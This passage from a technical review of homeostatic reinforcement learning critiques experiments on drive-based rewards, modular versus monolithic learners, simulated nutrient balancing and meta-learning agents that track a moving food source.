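The division also means that maximising this reward is not the same as minimising deviation. If hunger rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the robot loses 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If it then eats enough to return to 0.2, it gains 0.2/0.2 = 1. The net reward is 0.5, or 0.4 with discounting, whereas under plain drive reduction the loss and gain would cancel before discounting. An agent could accumulate reward by repeatedly getting hungry and eating. The robot doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its cycles became as short as possible in the easiest world.

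### One scarcity factor for every resource

Cos and colleagues set λ to a different value in each of three worlds. Their description of its effect doesn't match the printed formula:

| World | λ | Factor from the formula | Effect that Cos and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.9 | 0.53 | Reward divided by two |
| Abundant | 0.3 | 0.77 | Reward scaled by three |
| Scarce | 0.1 | 0.91 | Reward scaled by ten |

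The formula gives about 1.7 times as much reward for the same improvement in the scarce world as in the ideal one. If "scaled by ten" means multiplied, the ratio would be twenty. This discrepancy may arise partly because λ has two definitions. In the experiments it is a rate, so 0.1 means one object every ten steps, but elsewhere it is the average time between objects. Using those times in the formula would divide the reward by about 2, 4 and 11, which is closer to the numbers in the description, but scarcity would then lower the reward. Cos and colleagues write in one place that longer gaps between successful interactions make the reward smaller, and in others that scarcity magnifies it.

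Whichever version they ran, λ is a single number for the whole world. It multiplies the rewards for eating, resting and interacting equally, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer the rarer resource. Cos and colleagues expected their formula to encourage that preference, and the separate priorities in Konidaris and Barto's robot can produce it. An actor-critic that used tables initialized to zero would make the same choices at any value of λ. With neural networks, a larger reward can change how training proceeds, much as a higher learning rate can. The experimenters also supply λ, so the robot doesn't estimate it from its own experience.

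### Results in the three worlds

In the ideal world, every object offers food, shelter and interaction. In the abundant world, every object offers interaction and either food or shelter. In the scarce world, each object offers only one of the three: half offer food, a quarter shelter and a quarter interaction. Cos and colleagues ran each condition twenty times, pausing training every 2,000 decisions to test the robot.

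By the end of training, an average cycle took 11 behaviours in the ideal world, 18 in the abundant world and 26 in the scarce world. In tests that started from severe deficits, roughly 88% of behaviours succeeded in the abundant world and 54% in the scarce one. At these rates, an average cycle would include about 16 successes and 2 failures in the abundant world, and 14 successes and 12 failures in the scarce world. The scarce world's longer cycles therefore seem to come almost entirely from failed behaviours.

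The average drive fell to about 0.05 in the abundant world and 0.035 in the scarce one. A lower drive means the robot is closer to balance, so it did slightly better where resources were scarce. These figures are hard to interpret because the test cycles began with an average drive of more than 0.7. In a cycle of 18 behaviours, the starting state alone would add about 0.04 to the average, which is more than the total reported for the scarce world. The averages may come from periods without such restarts, or they may include negative values. The printed definition of a drive is a signed difference, so an excess of one variable could cancel a deficit in another.

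Cos and colleagues also compared the robot's choices with a policy that always serves the most urgent drive. Agreement rose from 20% to 72% in the ideal world and reached about 65% in the abundant world. They attribute the remaining 28% in the ideal world to the robot's random choices. But a random choice among three behaviours picks the most urgent one a third of the time, so random choices explain only about 13 of those 28 points. The rest may not be mistakes, because every object in the ideal world allows every behaviour. The robot has to deal with all three needs before a cycle ends, and the order makes little difference to how many behaviours it performs.

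In the scarce world, the robot mostly did whatever the nearest object afforded. Cos and colleagues attribute this change of strategy partly to the availability of resources and partly to the reward, but availability alone may explain it. When an object affords only one behaviour, the other two fail, and the robot can perceive which one will work. A fixed reward for each successful behaviour would therefore also favour this strategy.

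### Did the reward improve adaptation?

Cos and colleagues conclude that a subjective component in the reward speeds up learning and makes behaviour more stable. But they did not run the same robot with a conventional reward, a comparison needed to support that conclusion. They used the policy that always serves the most urgent drive only as a standard for describing the robot's choices. Their only example of an agent with a fixed reward is a hypothetical "compulsive glutton" that keeps eating after it is full.

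The glutton is a weak baseline. A common fixed reward, which Cos and colleagues mention, gives a positive value for reaching a target and a negative one for every step before it. If the target were a state with all drives close to zero, an unnecessary meal would add a penalty and delay the final reward, so the robot would have no reason to overeat. It would also learn directly to keep its cycles short. The hedonic formula already concentrates the reward near the balance point, so a robot trained with it might behave much like this one. A second control could keep the hedonic formula but hold λ constant across the worlds. Without it, one cannot separate the effect of the scarcity factor from the effects of the affordances and the encounter rate, which changed at the same time.

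The evidence for faster learning is that cycle lengths settled about as quickly in the scarce world as in the abundant one. Cos and colleagues say this took 80 decisions, but their graph counts cycles, and 80 decisions would be only three or four cycles. If they meant 80 cycles, the robot would have needed 2,080 behaviours in the scarce world and 1,440 in the abundant one, based on the final cycle lengths. It would have had more practice in the scarce world, and more time, because objects there were further apart.

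Each run also took place in a single, unchanging world with one value of λ. Cos and colleagues write that their agent could switch between strategies as its environment changed, but they didn't test this. If an ideal world had become scarce halfway through a run, λ would have stayed at 0.9 until someone reset it. The robot might still have switched strategies because it perceives affordances, but that would be a benefit of its senses, not its reward. The experiment shows that one robot design can learn to look after itself in three different worlds, but the enhanced adaptation in the paper's subtitle remains a hypothesis.

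### Rewards that evolve

An earlier study, *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, 2005), did include a changing world. It used a genetic algorithm to find a reward function by selecting, recombining and mutating candidates over many generations. The paper uses "valency" to mean how good or bad an agent judges the result of a behaviour to be.

Their agents have one or two internal variables with ten levels, from 0.1 to a target of 1.0. A variable loses a tenth of its value at each step, and the chosen action adds 0.1, subtracts 0.1 or has no effect. At the target, adding 0.1 exactly offsets the loss. Each agent inherits a reward value for each possible change of level, then learns by Q-learning for at least 10,000 cycles. The genetic algorithm scores each agent on how well it brings its variables to the target and keeps them there. It uses this objective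 score to select the subjective reward, as in the searches by Singh and colleagues.

Damoulas and colleagues compared these agents with others whose action values evolved directly, without learning during life. Both methods produced perfect agents with one variable and an unchanging world. With two variables and a score that required the best choice every time, evolution alone had produced no perfect agent after 50,000 generations. The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so that an action that had raised a variable now lowered it. The learning agents still reached the maximum score, while the non-learning agents' scores stayed low and fluctuated. Even when the reversal came only every 600 generations, the non-learning agents' scores dropped suddenly each time.

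The learning agents coped when the actions swapped roles because their inherited reward depended on the internal state, and a rise towards the target is good whichever action causes it. An inherited preference for a particular action became wrong after the swap. The reward should offer the same advantage if the change happens within one lifetime, although the agent would first have to correct its old action values. The experiment did not test this, because each agent lived in a single world and began with a new value table. The comparison is also stronger evidence for the benefit of learning than for the benefit of evolving the reward. A designer could have written a reward of 1 for every rise towards the target, and nothing in the results suggests that the evolved rewards were better.

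### Drives based on recent experience

Cos and colleagues suggest that their robot would adapt faster if it could predict λ. Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber (2014), in *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same goal differently, using drives that depend on what the agent has recently received. The drives form a unit vector with one entry for each resource. Whenever the agent receives a resource, the vector turns away from that resource and towards those the agent has received least.

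Suppose the entries are 0.6 for food and 0.8 for rest, each meal supplies 6 units, and the update rate is 0.01. The reward is the food entry times the size of the meal, so the first meal earns 3.6. The update then lowers the food entry to 0.43 and raises the rest entry to 0.90, so a second meal of the same size earns 2.58. Unlike λ, this rule changes the value of one resource relative to another.

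Kompella and colleagues tested the agent in a corridor of 50 cells, with food in cell 10 and a place to rest in cell 40. It stayed at one source until the other became more valuable, then walked to the other. In a maze with three rooms, it collected three resources in nearly equal amounts. In the corridor, they compared it only with an agent that moved at random, and the sources stayed in the same places. Their agent had a model of how its actions changed its position, so it could recalculate its policy whenever its drives shifted. An agent with the same model and a simpler rule for its drives might have switched between sources just as well.

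Kompella and colleagues chose planning partly because they see a weakness in Konidaris and Barto's method, which learns values for several drives and combines them to choose an action. The drives change quickly, and the state from which the robot learns doesn't include all of them. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to different rewards, and Kompella and colleagues warn that the robot may never settle on the best policy.

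## One learner for each need, or one learner for all

Konidaris and Barto's robot learned separate values for each of its drives, while Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned from one reward that combined all its drives. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these two arrangements in the same simulated world. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to changing environments and to agents with more needs.

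Both kinds of agent receive homeostatic rewards, so the comparison can show what separate learners add, but not that a homeostatic reward works better than a fixed reward for food.

### How the two agents choose

The monolithic agent computes one drive from all its internal variables. Its reward is the fall in that drive, and it learns one value for each action.

The modular agent has a separate learner, or module, for each variable. After every step, each module receives the fall in its own variable's drive and updates its own action values. The agent then adds up the modules' values and takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves:

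a = argmax over a of [ Q₁(s, a) + … + Q_N(s, a) ]

The monolithic agent thus settles conflicts between needs when it computes the reward, and the modular agent settles them when it picks an action.

Suppose the four-cell corridor has food in cell 4 and water in cell 1, and each step that ends at a resource restores one unit of it. The agent is in cell 4 and is 3 units short of water. Each module's drive is the square of its variable's deviation, as in the 2022 experiment. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the gradual loss of food and water, fully trained modules have these values:

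| | Stay | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Water module, 3 units short | 6.20 | 6.89 |
| Food module, at its set point | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Total for the full agent | 5.20 | 6.89 |
| Food module, 4 units short | 14.66 | 13.19 |
| Total for the hungry agent | 20.86 | 20.09 |

The full agent goes left. It would do so even if the food module gave both actions the same value, because the water module's difference of 0.69 would then decide the choice. The hungry agent stays, because leaving lowers the food module's value by 1.47. Once it has eaten enough to be only 2 units short of food, leaving lowers that value by 0.39, and the agent leaves for the water.

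### The grid and the networks

In the 2022 experiment, the agent lives in a grid with a different resource concentrated at each of four corners, ten cells apart. Its four internal variables start at 0.5 and have set points of 5. Each variable falls by 0.004 per step and rises by the amount of the corresponding resource in the cell the agent enters. The resources never run out. The agent can move in four directions. It observes its four internal levels and the amounts of all four resources in the three-by-three block of cells around it. It learns during a single life of 30,000 steps.

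The resources are hard to find. With the widths that Dulberg and colleagues give, the amount of resource three cells from a corner is about 1% of the peak, so an agent starting in the centre sees almost nothing. Keeping the variables topped up is easier, because a full variable takes 1,250 steps to reach zero and walking between neighbouring corners takes ten. An agent that finds all four corners early should therefore do well.

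The internal levels vary continuously, so the agents use deep Q-networks (DQNs) instead of tables. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value of every action from the agent's observations and trains on batches of stored past steps. The monolithic agent has one network with hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the modular agent has four networks with hidden layers of 500 units. Each agent has about 1.09 million trainable parameters in total, so a difference in parameter count cannot explain the results. But the modular agent learns from four reward signals at each step, while the monolithic agent learns from one.

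Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor on the monolithic agent and used the best value, 0.5, for both agents. If anything, this favoured the monolithic baseline. It also made both agents short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

### What the experiments found

The monolithic agent could do the task. For every set point the researchers tried, its internal levels were close to or slightly below that point over the last 1,000 steps of its life.

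They then varied the amount of random exploration. Both agents began by moving entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell to 1% over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The score was the average total deviation from the set points in the second half of life. The monolithic agent did better with longer exploration periods. The modular agent did about equally well with any period, and with a single step it matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

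Another test ran each agent 50 times, with an exploration period of 5,000 steps. The modular agent reached stable levels sooner, while the monolithic agent overshot its set points before settling. From step 15,000 onward, the researchers held the fourth variable at 20, a level neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three variables stable, but the monolithic agent's other variables became unstable and did not clearly recover.

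The 2023 article reports that modular agents were also robust in environments that changed over time and coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. These results bear more directly on adaptation than those from holding one bodily variable constant, which is an unusual kind of change.

### Does competition between needs produce exploration?

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module exploits what it has learned, the others get to explore. When hunger dominates, the agent follows the food module's values to food, and the water module learns from places its own values would not have led to. The reverse happens when thirst dominates. They offered this as a hypothesis in their 2022 paper. In their 2023 article, based on a supporting analysis, they attribute the robustness to change and to additional needs partly to this kind of exploration and partly to more efficient representation.

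Varying the exploration period partly tests whether the modular agent does better because it sees more of the grid. If so, extra random moves should help the monolithic agent catch up, and they did. The best monolithic agents came close to the modular one or equalled it, so much of the monolithic design's disadvantage with short exploration periods probably came from failing to find the resources.

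This doesn't show why the modular agent explores. A monolithic agent with several needs also has a reason to leave the food when it gets thirsty, and it can discover things on the way. The benefit might come from having several networks, whatever their rewards. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value functions on different samples of experience. This method reduces interference between tasks without needing a separate reward for each function. A useful control would be an agent with four networks that all learn from the combined reward. If it explored as well as the modular agent, competition between needs would not be the explanation.

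### The agents also had different rewards

The drive function further complicates the 2022 comparison, because the four modules' drives do not add up to the monolithic agent's drive. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents n = 4 and m = 2, so the monolithic agent's drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. For a single variable, this formula gives the squared deviation, so the modules' drives add up to the sum of the squared deviations.

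The difference matters when an agent has found only one resource. Suppose food is at its set point and the other three variables are 4 units short. One extra unit of food gives the food module a penalty of 1. The monolithic agent's penalty is only about 0.02, because the joint drive rises from 27.71 to 27.73. It therefore has little reason to stop eating while its other needs are unmet, which may explain why it overshot its set points. This may also explain part of the exploration result, because an agent that gains little by leaving the first resource will be slow to find the others.

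The effect is even larger when one variable is fixed at 20. That variable is 15 units above its set point and contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. If another variable is 1 unit short and the rest are in balance, correcting the deficit would normally give the monolithic agent a reward of 1. With the fixed variable, the agent receives only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the corresponding module still receives 1. Dulberg and colleagues note that a fixed variable contributes no reward of its own, but in the joint drive it also removes most of the reward for correcting the others. A perfect learner would still respond to such small rewards, but a network trained on rewards hundreds of times larger may fail to detect them. The monolithic agent's poor recovery is therefore weak evidence against using a single learner.

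The same formula makes the monolithic agent's task more complicated. At the start of life, when all four variables are 4.5 units short, filling one of them earns it 5.4, but filling the last one once the other three are full earns it 20.25. A module earns 20.25 in both cases, because its reward depends on only one internal level. The monolithic network has to learn how the four levels combine, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of needs. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives this growth as a reason for using modules to model human behaviour. In the 2022 experiment, each module still observes all four levels, so it has to learn which ones to ignore.

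Setting n = 2 and m = 1 could separate the two effects. The joint drive would then be the sum of the squared deviations, and the monolithic agent's reward would equal the sum of the modules' rewards. Keramati and Gutkin's theory requires m to be greater than 1, so that one need can reduce the reward for meeting another, but a comparison of architectures doesn't need that condition. If the modular agent still learned faster, the advantage would come from its separate learners.

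### Problems with adding the values

Each module learns as though it will control every later action, because its update uses the maximum over its own values. The other modules also influence what the agent does next, so when needs conflict, the sum of their values can overestimate what the agent can achieve.

An agent with four unmet needs stands in the centre of a small grid, with one resource a single step away in each direction. Visiting a resource meets the corresponding need completely and is worth 1. The agent can also stay where it is, and the discount factor is 0.5. Each module assigns staying a value of 0.5, the discounted value of collecting its own resource on the next step, so the total for staying is 2. Going to one resource is worth 1 to that module and 0.25 to each of the other three, whose resources are then two steps away. The total is 1.75, so the agent stays. Nothing has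 changed at the next step, so it stays again and never collects anything, although visiting the four resources in turn would have a discounted value of 1.33. The same happens with any discount factor between 1/3 and 1.

The modular agent in the 2022 experiment avoided this problem. Its resources were further apart and it could not stay still, although an agent can also waste time by moving back and forth.

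Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described a remedy in the 2003 paper from which Dulberg and colleagues take their method of adding values. Each module can update its estimate using the action the whole agent takes next, instead of the action that module values most. The modules' values then add up to the value of the combined reward, and the agent can learn the best policy for that reward. A monolithic agent with the same combined reward has the same best policy, so any remaining advantage of the modules would be that they learn it faster.

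Adding values also requires the modules to use comparable scales. If a designer doubles one module's rewards, its influence on the agent's choices doubles too. Dulberg and colleagues favour separate modules partly because the relative importance of different goals may be unknown or may change, and because the brain may not use a common currency for them. But adding action values together treats them as a common currency. Equal weights suit the researchers' grid, where all four variables have the same set point and run down at the same rate. For a robot that regulates both its temperature and its battery, someone would still have to decide how many degrees are as bad as a missing unit of charge. The researchers suggest training another agent to adjust the weights as circumstances change, but this would add another learning problem.

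### Work since 2023

Later papers mostly cite the result without repeating the experiments. Yoshida and colleagues mark the 2023 article as of outstanding interest and say its results suggest that modules improve efficiency in complex environments. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites it as evidence for keeping objectives separate, but concedes that an agent with several drives can still have a single reward, since a fixed drive function combines the drives into one number. The peer-reviewed papers listed for 2024 and 2025 in Cohen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) include no further test of the modular agent.

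The agent that Laurencon and colleagues described in 2024 kept two variables near their set points without a separate learner for each, so modules are not necessary when there are few needs. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that agents with more specialised modules were better at learning a navigation task and generalising to new versions of it. Those modules served different functions within one task rather than different needs, which is another reason to think that some of the benefit of giving each need its own learner may come from modularity in general.

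Exploration can also be dangerous. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, studied agents that combine several value functions to explore safely, and identified a trade-off between safety and efficiency. The 2022 grid experiment could not reveal this trade-off because every agent lived for all 30,000 steps, however badly it met its needs.

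## Deep learning agents that must keep themselves alive

Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University, working with various colleagues, has built agents that can die, unlike the agents in that grid. An agent dies when an internal variable strays too far from its set point, so survival time can serve as the objective score.

This line of work began with Ashby's homeostat. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) argues that the homeostat was general but could not handle large problems because it searched its settings at random. The paper gives it a new objective, maximising the probability of surviving many steps in a row, which is close to keeping drive low. If an agent with drive D survives a step with probability e^(−D), it survives several steps with probability e^(−(D₁ + D₂ + …)), so the policy with the best chance of survival is the one with the smallest total drive.

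Yoshida's later agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the value table. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) describes a "neural homeostat" with continuous motor control, which means the agent sets the forces in its own body instead of choosing from a short list of moves. It gets no reward for walking, but its food is some distance away, so it must learn to move to keep its energy up. A very simple reward can therefore produce complicated behaviour.

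*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2024) scaled the method up and tested it in two new environments. The trained agents in both changed their behaviour according to their internal state. Another version learned from images. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, homeostatic reward has since worked on a physical robot.

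### Which homeostatic reward learns best

There are several ways to turn a drive into a reward, and the 2021 and 2024 papers both compared definitions from earlier studies. In both, rewarding the agent for the fall in drive from one step to the next gave the best results. These comparisons included only homeostatic rewards, so they don't show that this reward works better than a conventional reward for finding food.

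Death may be part of the explanation. The most obvious alternative is the plain penalty on drive, which favours the same policy if the agent lives forever. But if the agent dies at step T, the discounted sum of its homeostatic rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1) D_T

The last term equals what the agent would lose by staying at the lethal deviation forever. A plain penalty has no such term, because it stops when the agent dies.

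Suppose drive D is the squared deviation, a deviation of 1 is fatal, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent at a deviation of 0.5 can either stay there indefinitely or die on the next step. If it receives a penalty of (1 − γ)D at each step, the discounted penalties total 0.25 if it stays alive and 0.01 if it dies, so dying is the better choice. If its reward is instead the fall in drive, it gets 0 for staying alive and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for dying. A designer could fix the first scheme by adding a large penalty for death, but would then have to choose its size.

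A reward for the fall in drive also comes at a more useful time, because the agent receives all of it as soon as it eats. Under a plain penalty, the benefit of a meal is spread over all the later steps, and the network has to learn to connect those steps with the meal.

### A four-legged agent with two nutrients

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) asked whether such agents balance their diets as animals do. Their agent has a simulated four-legged body with eight joints and moves around a walled area containing ten red and ten blue food balls. A neural network sets the torque at each joint every 0.05 seconds. Its inputs are the body's posture and joint movements, the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in twenty directions, and the agent's levels of two nutrients, also called red and blue.

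Both nutrients have a set point of 0. In the basic version, each falls by 0.00015 per step, and a ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient of its colour. The agent therefore needs one ball of each colour about every 33 seconds to offset this loss. It dies if either nutrient reaches 1 or −1. Starting from the set point, it would die after about five and a half minutes without food.

The reward is 100 times the fall in the sum of the two squared deviations. An agent that is 0.3 short of red gets 100 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 5 for a red ball, whatever its level of blue. Eating brings no other reward, but Yoshida and colleagues also subtract small penalties for tilting the body and using the joints. If the tilt is in radians, an agent lying on its back loses about 0.05 per step, so in five seconds it loses about as much as it gained from the red ball.

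The agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Training took up to 150 million steps, or 87 days of simulated time, and some of it went into learning to walk.

### How the agents compromise on a poor diet

Biologists have studied what animals do when their only food has the wrong balance of nutrients. An animal in this position must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or some of each. Suppose it needs 10 units of red and 10 of blue, and its food contains three units of red for every unit of blue. The researchers compared three patterns that biologists have described:

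| Pattern | How the animal compromises | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Gets as near to the target as the food allows | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance | Exceeds one target by as much as it misses the other | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction | Meets its need for blue and ignores red | 30 | 10 |

Yoshida and colleagues gave all their agents the same reward formula and learning settings, and varied only the body's metabolism. In one body, the two nutrients rose and fell independently. In another, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, as animals can make sugar from protein. In the last, the red nutrient stayed constant.

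After training, the researchers froze the networks and gave all twenty balls the same contents, whatever their colour. They varied the proportion of red in those contents from 20% to 80% and ran twenty sessions of 8,000 steps with each mixture. The three metabolisms produced the three patterns in the table, in the same order. Biologists had previously seen these patterns in locusts.

The squared drive explains the first result, because an agent that minimises squared deviations gets as close to its target as it can. In the body that converts nutrients, only the total matters, so 15 units of red plus 5 of blue supply the 20 units it needs. That body is never short of one nutrient while it has too much of the other, and its agent ate only when short of both. The agent with independent nutrients chose the colour it lacked.

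An agent that stays as close as possible to its set point doesn't necessarily live as long as possible. When the nutrients are independent, no agent can live on the three-to-one food forever. One that starts at the set point and stays as close to it as the food allows runs out of blue after about 11,100 steps. It would last about 13,300 steps if it ate more, so that its surplus of red always equalled its shortage of blue.

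Weighting the drives also changed the pattern. When the researchers kept the independent metabolism but made blue up to 16 times as important as red, the agents shifted from the closest-distance pattern towards ignoring how much red they ate. In the example, a weight of 16 would make the best intake 22.8 units of red and 7.6 of blue. An agent eating this much would die from its surplus of red after about 5,200 steps, before the end of a session. Many of the simulated agents did die early on some foods. Yoshida and colleagues averaged only over the survivors and left out foods with too few survivors, so their curves probably understate how strongly the weights changed behaviour.

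### When the colours stopped meaning anything

The agents with independent nutrients also showed a small failure to adapt in the feeding test. On foods rich in red, they took in more red than the theory predicts. Yoshida and colleagues think this happened because the agents were short of blue and kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training. At 80% red, a blue ball supplied 0.08 units of red and only 0.02 of blue, so to make up a shortage of 0.1 units of blue, an agent had to eat five balls and take in 0.4 units of red.

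The homeostatic reward could not correct this mistake, because the agents had stopped learning. They also couldn't work it out as they went along, because their networks had no memory with which to compare nutrient levels before and after eating a ball. Even with a memory, they would have gained little from making this comparison during training, when the colours were always reliable. Yoshida and colleagues list adaptation among the things their model leaves out, and suggest letting a trained agent keep learning from homeostatic reward when its circumstances change. That would be a fairer test of whether the reward helps.

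### Learning how to adapt

Another way to make an agent adapt is to give its network a memory and train it in a world that keeps changing. A recurrent network has a memory because it passes some of its activity from each step to the next. Training adjusts the network's connections slowly, over many lives, but its activity can change within a few steps. If the training worlds differ in ways that the agent has to discover, the network can learn a procedure for discovering them and keep using it after training stops. This is called meta-reinforcement learning.

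*RL²* (2016) applied the idea to multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, whose chances of paying out are unknown. Each new bandit had 5, 10 or 50 arms with random payout probabilities, so a network had to try several arms and settle on the best each time, instead of memorising a good one.

Such networks usually receive the agent's last action and last reward along with its current observation. The agents in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), for example, feed all three into an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024), Horibe and Yoshida proposed meta-reinforcement learning as a way to achieve robust homeostasis, and Yoshida tested a version of this a year later.

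### Three arms and a moving source of food

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, describes an agent with one internal variable, energy, whose set point is 0. At each step it picks one of three arms or rests. One arm has food and delivers it with probability 0.9, and the other two deliver nothing. At each step there is a 1% chance that the food moves. The agent's energy then changes from x to

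x − 0.05 + 0.12 × I

where I is 1 if the agent has eaten and 0 if it hasn't. The agent dies when its energy is 1 above or below the set point, and each life lasts at most 2,000 steps. The homeostatic reward is 100 times the fall in squared deviation. Yoshida also subtracts a small constant for choosing any arm, to make the agent's behaviour easier to see in the graphs.

To balance its energy, the agent must eat on about 42% of its steps (0.05/0.12). If it picks arms at random, it eats on only 30% of its steps, loses 0.014 units of energy per step on average, and starves after about 70 steps when it starts from the set point. If it always picks the arm with food, it gains 0.058 units per step and dies from overeating after about 17 steps. An agent that knows where the food is should therefore choose that arm on a little under half of its steps and rest on the other steps.

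An agent that relies on a single arm doesn't last long either. The food stays in one place for 100 steps on average, and when it moves, even an agent with its energy close to the upper limit starves within 40 steps. Over a full life, the food moves about twenty times, and the agent has to find it again each time.

A missed meal doesn't prove that the food has moved, because even the correct arm gives no food one time in ten. Suppose the agent has just eaten, keeps choosing the same arm, and the food is equally likely to move to either of the other two. After one miss, the chance that the food is still there is 91%. After two misses in a row it is 47%, still higher than the 26% for each of the other arms. After three it is 8%, and the agent should try another arm. By then it has lost only 0.15 units of energy. The corridor agent in the first section needed 693 steps at an empty food site before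 a mediocre alternative looked better.

### The missing record of the last action

Yoshida trained several agents on this task with PPO. All of them learned from homeostatic reward, and they differed in what their networks received:

| Agent | What its network receives |
|---|---|
| Plain homeostatic | Current energy |
| Homeostatic with last action, one reading | Current energy and last action |
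| Homeostatic with last action, four readings | Energy over the last four steps and last action |
| Standard meta-learning | Current energy, last action and last reward |

Yoshida froze the networks at regular intervals during training, measured how long the agents survived, and averaged the results over twenty runs. The plain agent did not survive long. In Yoshida's example, it did well only while the food stayed in one particular arm. Adding the last action as an input solved most of the problem, and agents with this input followed the food as it moved. Agents given four energy readings did better than those given one. The standard meta-learning agent, which Yoshida included as an upper bound, learned fastest and soon reached the limit of 2,000 steps.

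The plain agent's energy rises by 0.07 after a meal and falls by 0.05 otherwise, so a recurrent network can detect a meal by comparing the current reading with the previous one. But it cannot identify which arm provided the food. The network only produces a probability for each action, and the program then draws one action at random. Unless the program passes the result back, the network has no record of which action was drawn. If it gave each of three arms a probability of one third, a rise in energy would only confirm that one of them had food.

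An agent could avoid this problem by making each choice nearly certain, since it could then be fairly sure of what it had done. In principle, a plain agent could learn to search the arms in a fixed order and stop when its energy rose. But early in training its choices are nearly random, so it gets little useful feedback for learning this strategy. An agent that sees its last action can connect each meal to the arm it chose, even early in training.

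The four energy readings help in a similar way. The homeostatic reward depends on energy at two successive steps, so an agent that sees both can calculate it (apart from the small penalty for choosing an arm). With a single reading, the agent has to learn to store the previous one. Two readings would be enough, but Yoshida tried only one and four, so it isn't clear what the other two added.

The reason that showing the agent its reward worked even better is less clear. The change in energy is a simpler clue, because a meal always raises energy, while its effect on the reward depends on whether the agent is hungry. At an energy of −0.3, the reward is 3.7 for a meal and −3.3 for a miss, while at +0.3 it is −4.7 for a meal and 2.8 for a miss. The advantage may just be one of scale, since a network picks up large differences more easily. At either energy level, the two possible rewards differ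 by about 7, but the two possible energy readings differ by only 0.12. Giving the agent the change in energy multiplied by 50 as an input would test this.

Yoshida also suggests that the human ability to perceive rewards consciously may make learning more efficient in a similar way. The experiment gives no evidence for this, since the "perceived" reward is just another number in the network's input.

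### What the reward contributed

The homeostatic reward did not make these agents adapt, since the plain agent had the same reward as the others and still starved when the food moved. The best comparison is between the two agents with a single energy reading, because they differ only in whether the network receives the last action. The agent followed the food when it had that input and waited at an empty arm when it didn't.

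The reward did not change the networks during the tests, and the homeostatic agents given the last action did not observe it. They found the food again by combining what they sensed with what they remembered. The reward had trained them earlier to use this information to stay alive.

Memory must also have been important, although Yoshida did not test an agent without it. Once an agent has found the food, it should rest on about half of its steps. After a rest, its last action is "rest", which doesn't identify the arm that had food, so the agent has to remember it. Testing a network with the same four energy readings and the last action, but no recurrent connections, would show how much of the agents' success depends on longer memory.

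Yoshida's plain agent had an accurate reading of its internal state and a reward based on it, but it lacked a fact about its own behaviour that no measurement of its energy could supply. This makes a claim in *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) look too simple. The paper proposes that agents should use estimates of their internal state both as their main reward and to control how they learn and act, and predicts that this will link regulating the body with adapting behaviour.

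Yoshida's experiment doesn't show whether homeostatic reward was useful even for training. A network with the same inputs might do just as well with a reward of 1 for every step it survives, because it would still have to avoid both starvation and overeating. A reward of 1 per meal might also work, since an agent that dies of overeating gets no more meals. The homeostatic reward probably has an advantage over both because it immediately reflects whether a step has brought the agent closer to balance, whereas a survival reward is the same at every step until the agent dies. That could make training faster, but it would not give the trained agent another way to find food.

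Yoshida tested the agents in the same world they had trained in, with three arms and a 1% chance that the food would move, so they had already learned to handle this kind of change. If the food began to move every five steps, or if eating started to lower the agent's energy, a frozen network might fail, as the four-legged agents did when the colours of their food lost their meaning.

### A harder test of survival

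*EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) presents a set of three-dimensional worlds that test agents on tasks they haven't met in training. An agent must maintain its food, water and body temperature and avoid injury. The training worlds become harder in stages, from open fields with food to terrain with a predator and a cycle of day and night. The reward comes from changes in the agent's internal state, and its formula stays the same throughout.

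Lee et al. trained three algorithms with this reward. DreamerV3, which has a memory and learns a model of the world that it uses to plan, survived longest at every stage. PPO and a DQN coped only with the easiest world. On seven unfamiliar tasks, human players succeeded almost every time, far outperforming all three algorithms. DreamerV3 did best of the three, but its results were uneven, and training in harder worlds did not reliably improve them. The reward cannot explain the gap between DreamerV3 and the other two, because all three used the same one. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of memory, because DreamerV3 differs from the others in too many other ways.

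## A classifier that depends on what it classifies

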